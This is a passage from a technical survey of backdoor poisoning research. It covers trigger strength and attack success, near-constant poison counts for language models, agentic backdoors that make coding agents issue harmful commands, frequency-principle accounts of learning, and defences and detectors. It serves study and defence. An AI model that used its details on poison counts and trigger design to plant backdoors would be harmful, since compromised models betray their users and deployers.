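In Seddik and Seddik's model, a stronger trigger never lowers the ASR once it is strong enough to matter. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn and colleagues found that strengthening the trigger can lower the ASR. They studied regularised linear classifiers on much the same three clouds of data, with about as many input dimensions as training examples. The main difference is that they varied the trigger's strength during training but tested every classifier with a trigger of one fixed strength. They argue that an attacker may be free to edit training images heavily, while the sticker on a real stop sign has to be a certain size.

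They calculate the trigger alignment, which is the weight that the trained classifier puts on the trigger direction. For the squared loss, when the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, it is

$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the data, the poison rate and the regularisation but not on $\alpha$. For a weak trigger the denominator is close to $B$, and the alignment grows with $\alpha$. For a strong one the term $C\alpha^2$ takes over, and the alignment shrinks roughly as $1/\alpha$. It is greatest at

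$$\alpha^2 = \frac{B}{C}$$

A classifier can learn a strong trigger with little weight, because if the patch is a hundred times as bright, a hundredth of the weight moves a poisoned training example equally far towards the attacker's label. Once these examples have the right score, a larger weight brings no benefit, and regularisation penalises it. The classifier therefore barely responds to a weaker trigger at test time. Flynn and colleagues prove that the alignment also falls to zero under the logistic loss, the usual choice for classification, at a rate of at most about $(\log \alpha)/\alpha$.

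When the poison rate is small, $C$ is nearly proportional to it, so poisoning fewer examples moves the peak towards stronger triggers. The best training strength is then roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the poison rate.

To test whether a deep network behaves the same way, Flynn and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to tell CIFAR-10 airplanes from automobiles. They put a two-by-two-pixel patch in the corner of 5% of the training images and changed those images' labels. They varied the patch's strength in training, always tested at a strength of 0.5, and averaged the results over 25 runs. As the training trigger became stronger, the ASR rose and then fell. Wu and colleagues' tests with faint overlays are consistent with this result, since triggers weaker than the training trigger often failed.

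Clean accuracy in the ResNet-18 experiment rose with trigger strength. When the trigger is faint, the classifier has to fit some of the false labels by distorting how it uses the real features. It can fit those labels from a strong trigger alone, without that distortion.

The two papers agree about what a linear classifier learns. They differ in what they multiply it by. If the test trigger is as strong as the training trigger, its effect on the output is

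$$\alpha\,h(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha^2}{B+C\alpha^2}$$

which rises and levels off. If the test trigger has a fixed strength, its effect is a constant times $h(\alpha)$, which rises and then falls.

Seddik and Seddik's linear version has the same peak, although it does not appear in their attack success rates. For small $\pi$, their weight on the trigger is proportional to $\alpha/(1+\pi\alpha^2T^2/2)$, and with $\pi=1\%$ and $T=1$ it is greatest at a strength of about 14. Compared with a classifier trained at that strength, one trained at 25, the strength needed for an ASR of 90%, puts 14% less weight on the trigger, and one trained at 100 puts 72% less. A test trigger of strength 100 more than makes up for the lower weight at a training strength of 100, but one of strength 14 does not. In the quadratic version, the curvature eventually falls even faster, as $1/\alpha^2$.

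A final attack success rate is weak evidence of how easily a network learned a trigger unless the trigger's strengths in training and testing are both known. The strongest training trigger is also the most available one by Hermann and colleagues' definition. The network may well learn it fastest and still barely respond to a fainter copy at test time.

### Triggers along quiet directions

Two triggers with the same strength can differ greatly in cost, depending on how much clean data vary in the direction of each. Seddik and Seddik express this through $T$:

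$$T^2 = v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

If the trigger direction is a principal axis of the data, and the data have a standard deviation of $s$ along it, then $T = 1/s$. The required strength is proportional to $1/T$, and so to $s$. A trigger along an axis with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore needs a twentieth of the strength of one along an axis with a standard deviation of 2.

The formula that Seddik and Seddik use in their proofs implies that a trigger must be stronger in directions where the data already vary a lot. Their text says the opposite, describing $T$ as large in those directions and concluding that triggers hidden there can be weaker. In the experiments based on image datasets, they placed the trigger along the direction of greatest variance to imitate a stealthy attacker. According to the formula, this direction requires the strongest trigger. The strengths they found are therefore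 higher than other directions would need, but this choice does not affect the exponents.

Flynn and colleagues' results agree with the formula. They prove for the squared loss that, among triggers of equal strength, the classifier aligns most with the one along which clean data vary least. In their ResNet-18 experiment, they also replaced the patch with triggers of strength 0.5 along different axes of the data, and those along low-variance directions were the most effective.

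In such a direction, as with the black corners of MNIST images, little but regularisation constrains the weight. In the theory, the trigger's influence depends on

$$\frac{1}{\lambda+\tau s^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularisation and $\tau$ is a positive constant for a given dataset. Once $\tau s^2$ is small compared with $\lambda$, an even quieter direction helps very little.

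### 250 documents among billions of tokens

A trigger string is either present in a text or absent, so it has no obvious strength to vary. Research on language models has concentrated on how many examples an attacker needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model's training text was more than 20 times as long as the smallest's.

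Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. Each document began with normal text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. They also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and twice the usual amount of text. With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase at the end of training was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

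Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The poison rate was about 22 times lower for the larger model, but the result barely changed. It depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean data, as one might expect from the description-length argument.

The backdoor also appeared after similar numbers of poisoned documents at every model size, most consistently in the runs with 500. But the larger models had trained on far more clean text by then, so they learned the trigger more slowly than the small ones relative to total text.

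In these runs, model size and the amount of text mostly grew together. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could cancel out any weakening of the backdoor by dilution. The runs with half and double the usual text partly rule this out, since they vary the amount of text fourfold at a fixed model size. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) gives some support for the possibility. It compares two models from one family that learned a backdoor through a small set of added weights, and the 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

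Souly and colleagues then separated count from rate more directly. They resumed training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point, using a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. ASR depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen so far, largely regardless of the rate. However, when they put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of successive weight updates, which a few batches with many poisoned examples do not provide.

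The pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a smaller dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the same language switch from datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and in each case its ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. In the formula that best fitted these results, the required number of poisoned examples hardly grows with dataset size, increasing roughly as $\log\log n$ for a dataset of $n$ examples. They caution that other formulas could fit the same range.

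The number of poisoned examples a trigger needs also depends on the learning rate (the size of each weight update). With 1,000 fine-tuning examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for an ASR above 80% from 20 to 90.

### Harder behaviours and too little clean data

Writing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours, and most of these tests came soon after the poisoning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers, its ASR fell below 30%. Similar training brought the poisoned Pythia model's ASR close to zero. Therefore, 250 poisoned examples is not a general threshold for a backdoor that survives a full, realistic training process.

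In a harder test, Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that write computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue one particular harmful command. With 250 poisoned documents, the final ASR was 0% at all three sizes, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts contained the command.

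There was no clear threshold at larger counts either. With a rare string as the trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents, the final attack success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest, with one run per model. At a higher poison rate, three runs of the largest model ended between 3.8% and 20.0%, so chance could explain the middle model's much higher rate.

The comparison with 250 documents in the earlier work is imperfect because the behaviour was more complex, the later training may have weakened it, and the poisoned documents averaged only about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. How the documents presented the rule also had a large effect. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and an ordinary file path as the trigger, the largest model's final ASR was 92.7% when the documents stated the rule in prose and 3.2% when they showed it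 in sample conversations.

For fine-tuning, *SilentCall* (2026) reports a threshold in the number of poisoned examples that is much higher than in the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The backdoor makes an agent misuse its tools. The 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, and 750 were not enough even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Sorting the runs by poison rate showed no steady trend.

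In these runs, clean examples teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found a more surprising effect of clean examples in an 8-billion-parameter model being fine-tuned to answer in German when a user gave the name Michael. Fine-tuning on 5,000 poisoned examples alone did not produce the backdoor, but adding clean examples to them did. Without clean data, even 20 times as many poisoned examples led to German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

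Another test kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and changed only the share that were poisoned. The rate of German answers rose to 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, then fell to 0% when all of them were. Above 30%, the backdoor weakened as the number and share of poisoned examples increased, so neither can fully explain its strength. A likely reason is that a name that occurs in every example can't help the model predict a behaviour, because no examples show what happens without the name.

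### Why the count might stay constant

Seddik and Seddik present their budget curve as a theoretical counterpart to the near-constant count. The two are compatible, but the curve does not predict a constant count. Its formulas contain the poisoned fraction $\pi$ and the trigger strength $\alpha$, but not the number of examples. If $\alpha$ stays the same, $\pi$ must too, so a dataset 22 times as large needs 22 times as many poisoned examples.

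To keep the number of poisoned examples constant, the attacker would have to make the trigger 4.7 times as strong for a model with fixed features, or 2.2 times as strong for one that learns features. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every model size. The theory could still fit their results if the larger models represented that trigger about twice as strongly internally, but the experiments did not measure this.

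The formula for trigger alignment has the same limitation because it also depends on the poison rate. A third solvable model, from *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), predicts how poisoning harms performance on clean text but does not predict attack success.

Li and Liu's theory of image classifiers comes closer, although they did not design it for this purpose. In it, the time needed to learn a trigger of fixed size is proportional to $1/\pi$. A language model typically reads its training text only once, which means that the time available is proportional to the number of examples, $N$. The model has enough time if

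$$N \ge \frac{\text{constant}}{\pi}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \pi N \ge \text{constant}$$

and $\pi N$ is the poison count. By this reasoning the total amount of clean data drops out, because a larger dataset makes the poison rarer and the training longer in equal measure. A higher learning rate should also lower the required count, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

This extrapolates from a two-layer network to large language models and assumes that clean examples don't affect the response to the trigger. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, clean examples did affect it. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch in Pythia. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 20 poisoned examples at the beginning were enough to plant a backdoor, but the same number after a long run of clean examples was not. They guess that the clean examples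 had moved the weights to a point from which the backdoor was harder to learn.

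## Why networks learn smooth functions first, and whether a backdoor is one

Networks usually fit triggered examples early in training, which the budget curve does not explain because it only relates a trigger's strength to its final ASR. One explanation relies on function frequency, which is how rapidly a network's output changes as its input changes. Networks tend to fit the slowly changing parts of a function before the rapidly changing ones, which is called spectral bias or the frequency principle. If the backdoor is the smoother part of what a network has to learn, the network should learn it first.

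### Slow waves before fast ones

*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes image frequency from function frequency, which are easy to confuse. Image frequency is how rapidly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, so a fine checkerboard has a high image frequency. Function frequency is high if a small change to a pixel can change the network's answer. If adding a faint checkerboard to an image doesn't change the network's answer, the network has a low function frequency in the checkerboard's direction, even though the pattern has a high image frequency.

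In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with 5 to 50 cycles each. The network fitted the lowest-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest.

They also shifted the trained network's weights by random amounts and found that the fast waves were much less robust than the slow ones. Weight settings that produce high frequencies therefore seem to fill only a small part of weight space, which resembles Scimeca and colleagues' account of why networks prefer simple cues. Another reason networks learn smooth functions first is that a ReLU network's output can't change faster than the product of its layers' weight norms allows, and those norms grow only gradually during training.

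The principle also holds for real images. Xu and colleagues split the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 into a smooth part, which averages the labels of similar images, and a remainder. In every network they tried, the error in the smooth part fell much faster than the error in the remainder. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) reports the same bias in modern classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Teaching material such as *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) now covers it too.

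Smoothness differs from the other meanings of "simple". Parity is a short rule, but changing any relevant bit reverses the answer, so it is a very high-frequency function. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why networks generalise poorly on parity.

### Two components, one a hundred times slower

For very wide networks, the order of learning follows from a short calculation with the neural tangent kernel, the type of kernel that Hermann and colleagues approximated. It is a matrix $K$ whose entry $K_{ij}$ gives the effect of a training step on example $j$ on the output for example $i$. Let $r$ be the list of errors on the training examples. With the squared loss and a small learning rate $\eta$,

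$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\eta K r$$

The matrix has eigenvectors $v_i$, which are patterns of error that training shrinks without changing their shape. Each has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and the error along it decays separately from the others:

$$r_i(t) = e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\, r_i(0)$$

If two components have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, the error in the first falls to 1% of its starting value when $\eta t = 4.6$. The error in the second is then still at about 95% of its starting value, and it reaches 1% only when $\eta t = 460$.

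This produces spectral bias because eigenvalues fall as frequency rises. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) reports that, for inputs spread evenly around a circle, the eigenvalues are roughly proportional to $1/\kappa^2$ at high frequencies $\kappa$. A tenfold increase in frequency therefore reduces the eigenvalue about a hundredfold. For inputs on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the eigenvalues fall as $1/\kappa^d$.

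Basri and colleagues also considered uneven data, which matters for backdoors because poisoned examples are rare. They found that

$$\text{learning time} \propto \frac{\kappa^d}{p}$$

where $p$ is the density of the training data in that region. They proved this for the circle and support it with experiments in higher dimensions. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) also proves that frequency bias persists when the training data are uneven.

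Suppose that triggered images occupy a region of their own with a hundredth of the usual density. A function of the same frequency would then take 100 times as long to learn there. On a circle, the function would need a tenth of the frequency to make up for this. In ten dimensions, dividing the frequency by about 1.6 would be enough, since $1.6^{10}$ is about 110. Smoothness could therefore easily outweigh rarity. However, this estimate applies a formula for pure waves far beyond the case it describes. The formula also assumes that the kernel stays fixed during training, which is true only in infinitely wide networks. A faint trigger also leaves an image close to its clean copy, so triggered images may not have a region of their own.

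### Shortcuts among the top eigenfunctions

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the same kernel to explain why networks learn shortcuts quickly. An eigenfunction is an eigenvector extended to all possible inputs, and the top ones have the largest eigenvalues. Their main result concerns linear networks and data that form clusters. Cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the data and has centre $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. If the centres lie at right angles to each other,

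$$\lambda_k = \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2 + \sum_j \pi_j\sigma_j^2$$

The sum is the same for every cluster, so the network first learns the feature with the largest $\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$. Lim and colleagues assume that most of the training data contain the shortcut, as in Waterbirds, which gives it a large eigenvalue. A trigger in 1% of the images lacks this advantage and would have to be about ten times as large to match a feature in every image. The product of poison rate and squared strength also determines the outcome in Seddik and Seddik's linear version.

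Lim and colleagues also calculate how much weight each feature has at the end of training with the squared loss:

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2 + \sum_j \pi_j\sigma_j^2}$$

As the feature gets larger, its eigenvalue keeps rising, but its weight rises and then falls, like the trigger alignment that Flynn and colleagues derived. Lim and colleagues say this limits the use of eigenvalues to judge a shortcut's influence after training. If the data vary very little within clusters, the weight is close to $1/\lVert\mu_k\rVert$ regardless of $\pi_k$. By this formula, a lower poison rate would then delay the learning of a trigger but hardly reduce its final weight.

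Penalising large outputs, a known remedy for shortcuts, did not remove the preference in their analysis.

Lim and colleagues extended the work to nonlinear networks, using a version of MNIST in which the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They put a three-by-three patch in the corner of 95% of the lower digits and 5% of the higher ones. In a small convolutional network, the features with the largest eigenvalues responded to the patch. In a fully connected network, a label based on the patch aligned more closely with the top eigenvectors as the patch grew from one pixel to seven by seven. But about half of the images contained the patch, so these results are weak evidence about a rare trigger.

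They also report that in a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels for Waterbirds and for photographs of faces aligned with the top eigenvectors better than the true labels did. They had chosen those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so some alignment was to be expected.

### Frequencies in a poisoned language model

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt to apply the frequency principle to backdoors, in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*. They trained BERT, a language model, to classify sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The trigger was a set of four rare letter strings in one experiment and the sentence "I watch this 3D movie" in another. They then analysed the model's outputs on clean and triggered reviews separately.

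Their method comes from Xu and colleagues. Each review $i$ has an embedding $e_i$, the list of numbers that represents its words inside the model, and an output $y_i$. The low-frequency part of the output is a weighted average over the set of reviews, with more weight on those whose embeddings are closer:

$$y_i^{\text{low}} = \frac{\sum_j G(e_i-e_j)\,y_j}{\sum_j G(e_i-e_j)}, \qquad G(z)=e^{-\lVert z\rVert^2/2\delta}$$

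Here $\delta$ sets how far the average reaches. The high-frequency part is the remainder, $y_i^{\text{high}} = y_i - y_i^{\text{low}}$. Two ratios summarise the split:

$$\text{LFR} = \frac{\lVert y^{\text{low}}\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert}, \qquad \text{HFR} = \frac{\lVert y^{\text{high}}\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

On triggered reviews, the low-frequency ratio stayed near 1 throughout training. The high-frequency ratio rose gradually on clean reviews and was typically about a hundredth as large on triggered ones. Wu and colleagues also compared each frequency part of the output with the same part of the labels. The low-frequency error fluctuated at first and then fell quickly on triggered reviews, while it fell slowly on clean ones. They conclude that networks learn the backdoor faster because it has a lower frequency. *SynGhost* (2024), which studies another backdoor in text classifiers, reports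 the same hundredfold gap.

### A defence that rescales frequencies

If the clean task is slow to learn because of its high frequency, lowering that frequency should help it catch up. Wu and colleagues built a defence on this idea, called MuScleLoRA, which has three parts:

- **Low-rank training.** The original weights stay frozen, and training changes only a small set of added weights, a technique known as LoRA.
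- **Rescaling.** In one layer, the defence multiplies the signals inside the added weights by fixed factors, which range from 1 to 28 for the smaller of two BERT models. If $u = 10x$, then $\sin(40x) = \sin(4u)$, so a network that receives $u$ can fit the same wave with a tenth of the frequency.
- **Gradient alignment.** The defender supplies 96 clean examples (128 for larger models) and steers each update towards the direction that lowers the loss on them.

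With $g$ for the gradient on the untrusted data and $g_c$ for the gradient on clean examples, the update uses

$$\hat g = (1-\mu)\,\frac{|g\cdot g_c|}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c + \mu\, g$$

where $\mu$ starts at 0 and rises to at most 0.1.

Wu and colleagues tested the defence against four attacks on each of four datasets. Two attacks insert words or a sentence, and the other two rewrite the text in a particular syntax or style. With the smaller BERT model, the defence lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 84% to 11%, and the average for each attack was below 15%. The defence worked less well on SST-2, where the ASR still averaged 23%.

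They also removed parts of the defence to see what each contributed. Averaged over the four attacks, the results for SST-2 and for AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, were:

| Training method | SST-2: ASR | SST-2: clean accuracy | AG News: ASR | AG News: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91% | 91% | 85% | 93% |
| Low-rank training only | 68% | 89% | 70% | 89% |
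| Gradient alignment only | 87% | 91% | 89% | 93% |
| Low-rank training and rescaling | 52% | 87% | 68% | 90% |
| Low-rank training and gradient alignment | 32% | 82% | 4% | 85% |
| All three | 23% | 87% | 6% | 87% |

Rescaling is the only part of the defense that follows from the frequency explanation. Without clean examples, adding it to low-rank training lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 16 percentage points on SST-2 but by only 2 on AG News. Most of the protection came from combining low-rank training with the clean examples. Adding rescaling to that combination mainly improved clean accuracy, and it slightly raised the ASR on AG News.

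These results give the frequency explanation some support on SST-2 and very little on AG News.

The tests on two larger models, GPT2-XL and Llama 2, are even less informative about frequency. For these models $\mu$ stayed at 0, so in the formula every update points along the gradient of the clean examples, and the poisoned data affect only the size of the step. Llama 2 still had an average ASR of 23% on SST-2.

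The clean examples can come from a different dataset. When Wu and colleagues took them from another collection of film reviews, the attack success rate on SST-2 rose by about 1 to 2 percentage points for the smaller BERT model. For the larger one, the change ranged from a 7-point fall to a 13-point rise. The scaling factors depend on the model, so the defender has to find suitable ones through trial runs.

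### One label makes a flat function

The frequency measurement has a more basic problem. All triggered reviews have the same label, so a network that has learned the backdoor gives nearly the same output on all of them. Averaging these outputs barely changes them, which leaves almost no high-frequency remainder. The high-frequency ratio must therefore be close to 0 for any trigger that works, whether it is a rare word or something very hard to recognise.

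For example, suppose an output of +1 means positive and −1 means negative, and two clean reviews with opposite labels are very close to each other. Their outputs average 0, so the whole of each output counts as high-frequency. Two triggered reviews with the attacker's label both have an output of +1, so their average is also +1 and none of the output counts as high-frequency. A network that memorised every triggered review separately, without learning the trigger, would get the same score on those reviews.

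A fairer comparison would use clean reviews of a single class, which also share one label. The hundredfold gap might then shrink a great deal or disappear. The number of examples may matter too. If the filter averages within each set, reviews in the smaller poisoned set have fewer close neighbours. An isolated review is averaged mostly with itself, so it has almost no high-frequency part.

The faster fall in error is a separate observation that agrees with the loss curves from other studies. But it may be partly because every triggered review has the same target label. A network that gave every review the attacker's label would make no errors on the triggered ones, so their error can fall before the network learns to distinguish them from clean reviews. In that case, the network would also be misclassifying clean reviews of the other class.

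Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) measured smoothness differently in *Backdoor Smoothing*, but their result has a similar limitation. They made 250 noisy copies of an image and calculated the entropy of the predicted classes, which is 0 if every copy gets the same class. Predictions varied less around triggered images than around clean ones. They also varied less in networks where the backdoor worked better, with a correlation of −0.58 on Fashion-MNIST and −0.77 on CIFAR-10.

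Such noise hardly ever removes a trigger. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value moves an image a distance of about 5.5, and a three-by-three patch that fully changes all 27 of its colour values moves it 5.2. But the noise is spread over 3,072 directions, and it typically moves the image only 0.1 along the direction of the patch. The test therefore shows that the output is stable around triggered images, but it doesn't reach the point where the output switches back.

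Grosse and colleagues found the same steadiness with patterns that were never in the training data but were optimized to send all images to one class.

### The step from a clean input to its triggered copy

A backdoored network has to do more than give one answer on all triggered inputs. It must also give a different answer on the clean copies. If the output is −1 for an image $x$ and +1 for $x + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the trigger pattern and $\alpha$ its strength, then somewhere between the two the slope is at least

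$$\frac{2}{\alpha}$$

Halving the trigger strength doubles the required slope. According to Rahaman and colleagues' argument, the network then needs larger weights, which take longer to develop. The kernel calculation also implies slower learning. A switch over a distance $\alpha$ is half a wave with a frequency of about $1/(2\alpha)$, so the learning time on the circle would grow as $1/\alpha^2$.

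The frequency principle therefore predicts that small or faint triggers are harder to learn, though this is inferred from the theory rather than measured. It doesn't imply that backdoors are easy to learn in general. A backdoored network's function is flat across triggered images and steep between each one and its clean copy. Good classifiers may have a similar shape even without a backdoor, since Fridovich-Keil found that changes improving accuracy on CIFAR-10 tend to raise the function's frequency overall but lower it near the examples of each class.

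A steep slope does not always require a rapidly oscillating function. Rahaman and colleagues placed data on a flower-shaped curve in the plane and made the target value oscillate rapidly along the curve. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned the fast oscillations, because it could fit them with a smoother function on the plane. A network may also be able to fit a trigger without rapid oscillation. For example, the corners of MNIST images are black, so a single steep ramp in one corner pixel's value is enough to detect a trigger there.

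Text may also be a special case. Wu and colleagues measure distance by comparing reviews position by position, so inserting a word near the beginning shifts every later word and can put the triggered copy far from the original. The required slope could then be small.

### Smooth classifiers and small triggers

An experiment by Cinà and colleagues tests the whole function, including the step. One of their classifiers, a support vector machine, judges an image by its similarity to training images:

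$$k(x,x') = e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}$$

A small $\gamma$ forces the classifier to be smooth. On MNIST, a three-by-three patch can move an image a distance of at most 3. At that distance, with the smallest $\gamma$ tested, 0.0005, the image and its triggered copy have a similarity of 0.996, so the classifier can hardly treat them differently. With the largest, 0.05, the similarity is 0.64.

Lowering $\gamma$ made the backdoor harder to learn. With a small $\gamma$ and strong regularisation, the classifier could be accurate on clean images and still resist the trigger. If the backdoor were the smoothest part of the task, limiting the classifier to smooth functions should have reduced clean accuracy before it weakened the backdoor. Larger or more visible triggers worked at more of these settings, as the slope argument predicts.

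Trigger size also mattered in Grosse and colleagues' experiments. Of 12 CIFAR-10 networks trained with a small trigger, four did no better than chance on triggered images, while all 12 trained with a larger one did very well. On Fashion-MNIST, the researchers changed each class's label to that of the next class, so a successful backdoor was not a constant function. The small trigger failed for 19 of 50 combinations of network and target class, and the larger one failed for 2.

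Those results concern final success, but other evidence shows whether networks learn the backdoor or the clean task first. Grosse and colleagues stopped training their CIFAR-10 networks early, at about 60% clean accuracy, and the backdoor already generally worked on more than 99% of triggered images. Cinà and colleagues observed the reverse in a pretrained ResNet-18 with 5% of the images poisoned. After 10 epochs, its clean accuracy was 96% but its ASR was only 42%, and training for 50 epochs instead raised the ASR only to 53%. The trigger's strength is only one possible reason the backdoor was learned slowly, because the attack also relabeled poisoned images from each class as the next class, and the network's pretraining had already helped it with the clean task.

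The best evidence on speed comes from *BackdoorBench*, where networks learned stronger versions of the same two triggers faster at a fixed poison rate. This fits both the slope argument and Li and Liu's theory, in which a larger trigger produces larger gradients. The two accounts differ in how much strength should matter. Halving the strength would make learning take four times as long if learning time grows as $1/\alpha^2$, and eight times as long in Li and Liu's model.

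## Low- and high-frequency patterns as triggers in images

Networks tend to fit the slowly changing parts of a function first. This frequency principle concerns function frequency, whereas a soft shadow across an image and a fine checkerboard differ in image frequency, so the principle doesn't imply that networks will learn the shadow sooner.

A very smooth function can detect a checkerboard trigger. Suppose the trigger brightens every other pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 10 steps out of 255 and darkens the pixels in between by the same amount. A detector only has to add up the first group of pixels and subtract the second. This sum is linear in the pixel values, so it doesn't oscillate. A trigger that brightens the left half of the image and darkens the right half has a very low image frequency, but the same kind of sum detects it, with the plus and minus signs in different places. Both triggers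 move the image a Euclidean distance of about 2.2, so the output has to change equally steeply between a clean image and its triggered copy. If networks learn one of them more readily, the reason must lie in the photographs or in the architecture.

### Sharp edges in the frequency spectrum

A common way to measure image frequency is the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. It rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns. If $x(n_1,n_2)$ is the value of a pixel in an image of $N \times N$ pixels, the weight of pattern $(k_1,k_2)$ is, up to a constant,

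$$X(k_1,k_2) \propto \sum_{n_1,n_2} x(n_1,n_2)\cos\frac{\pi(2n_1+1)k_1}{2N}\cos\frac{\pi(2n_2+1)k_2}{2N}$$

Pattern (0, 0) is uniform, and pattern (1, 0) changes gradually from light to dark. Pattern (31, 31), the finest in a CIFAR-10 image, changes sign at every pixel. The transform loses no information, so a researcher can alter a single weight and convert the result back into an image.

Brightness mostly changes gradually across a photograph, so the photograph's energy (the squared weights) falls roughly as $1/f^2$ with frequency $f$. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, found that many common triggers add a conspicuous amount of high-frequency energy. A patch does this because it has a sharp edge, and slow waves alone cannot add up to a sudden jump. A single bright pixel is the extreme case, with roughly equal energy at every frequency. Blending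 a second picture into a photograph also adds high-frequency energy, because it makes neighbouring pixels less alike.

Zeng and colleagues used these artifacts to build a detector. They trained it on the cosine weights of clean images and of images they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends. The training images contained none of the triggers used in the test. Across three datasets, the detector found 98.50% of triggered images on average. Judging from their accuracy figures, it also flagged about 2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 12% of clean traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, it found 90.50% of the images with a BadNets square, while a detector trained on raw pixels found 1.38%.

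A solid three-by-three square stands out at high frequencies because clean photographs have little energy there. But by the formula above, more than 80% of the square's energy lies in the lower half of both the horizontal and vertical frequencies, so a network need not learn the square through its high frequencies.

Zeng and colleagues also tested smooth triggers, which lack the artifacts. Random patches and photographs that they smoothed with a filter reached an average ASR of only 75.54%, and training took more epochs to converge. A smooth trigger that they optimised against an already trained network reached an ASR of about 95% within one epoch, while accuracy on the training data was still below 30%. Its final ASR was 97.25%. All of these triggers are low-frequency, so something else must explain the gap. The optimised pattern already pushed a clean network towards the target label, and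 a new network trained on the same photographs probably develops features that respond to it.

### The band that sets a class apart

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested whether classifiers learn low image frequencies first. They divided the spectrum into four bands and generated four datasets, each with four classes of artificial images. In each dataset, one class contained frequencies from a single band, the lowest in the first dataset and the highest in the fourth. The other classes contained frequencies from three or four bands.

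During the first 500 training steps, a ResNet-18 generally classified images from the class with only one frequency band better than images from the other classes. This held in all four datasets, even when that band contained the highest frequencies. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues conclude that networks learn the most distinctive frequencies first. But the network may instead have recognised the class by the absence of the other three bands.

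They found something similar in photographs of ten ImageNet classes. Zebras have unusually high energy at middle and high frequencies, and hummingbirds have unusually low energy at almost all frequencies. Early in training, the network's "zebra" predictions were correct more often than its predictions of most other classes, and it missed a smaller share of the hummingbirds.

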